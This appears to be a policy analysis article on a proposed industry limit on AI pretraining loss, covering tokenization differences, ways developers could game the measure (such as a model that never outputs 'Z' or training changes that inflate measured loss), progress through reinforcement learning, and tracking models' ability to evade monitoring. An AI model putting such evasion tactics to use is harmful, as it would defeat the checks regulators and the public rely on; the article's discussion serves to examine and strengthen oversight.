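OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, and their models divide text into tokens differently. Faisal reports that Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves, not the values. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would be inside Pachocki's range and the first far outside it.

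Davidmanheim thinks Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive common limit would restrict Anthropic more. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They seem to be right that the adjustment is easy, since developers could divide the total loss by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think an independent organisation could also provide a common set of text fairly easily.

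#### Gaming the measure

The loss on a token is usually calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is infinite if the model gave a probability of zero to a token that appears. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its average loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would never be low enough to cross a limit, however intelligent the model was.

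Auditors would notice that trick, but others would be subtler. Kaplan thinks that changes to the training method could worsen the measured loss without weakening the model, so developers could evade the rule while giving up almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A developer that stays below a compute threshold, by contrast, usually gives up some ability. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code, inspect the data and train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that some cases would remain unclear, such as when a developer has legitimate reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

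#### Progress outside the limit

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, which is how o3 far outscored GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's example that a limit on this loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A limit would also encourage the shift to reinforcement learning that Kaplan considers risky.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when pretraining loss stays the same. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight models' scores, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov isn't sure the ratio would hold, especially if a limit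 led every company to focus on the later stages of training.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that developers couldn't fully use under the limit. Progress could then jump if a developer broke the agreement or a rival stole the methods. Other ways of slowing AI have similar problems, since a company that has to move its chips away from research can move them back.

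The AI Futures Project nevertheless supports Pachocki's proposal, although it prefers other ways of slowing AI. Larsen and colleagues think that even a temporary delay would be useful, and that developers could add rules for later training once they had a common standard. This approach seems reasonable for a voluntary agreement, which developers can revise as they find loopholes. A law that relied on loss alone would be much riskier, because developers could exploit the loopholes until a legislature closed them.

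Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup would matter even if training runs never got larger, but outsiders can't measure it directly. Lorica likewise wants to track how much of the work on new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. A regulator would need a developer's internal records to check either.
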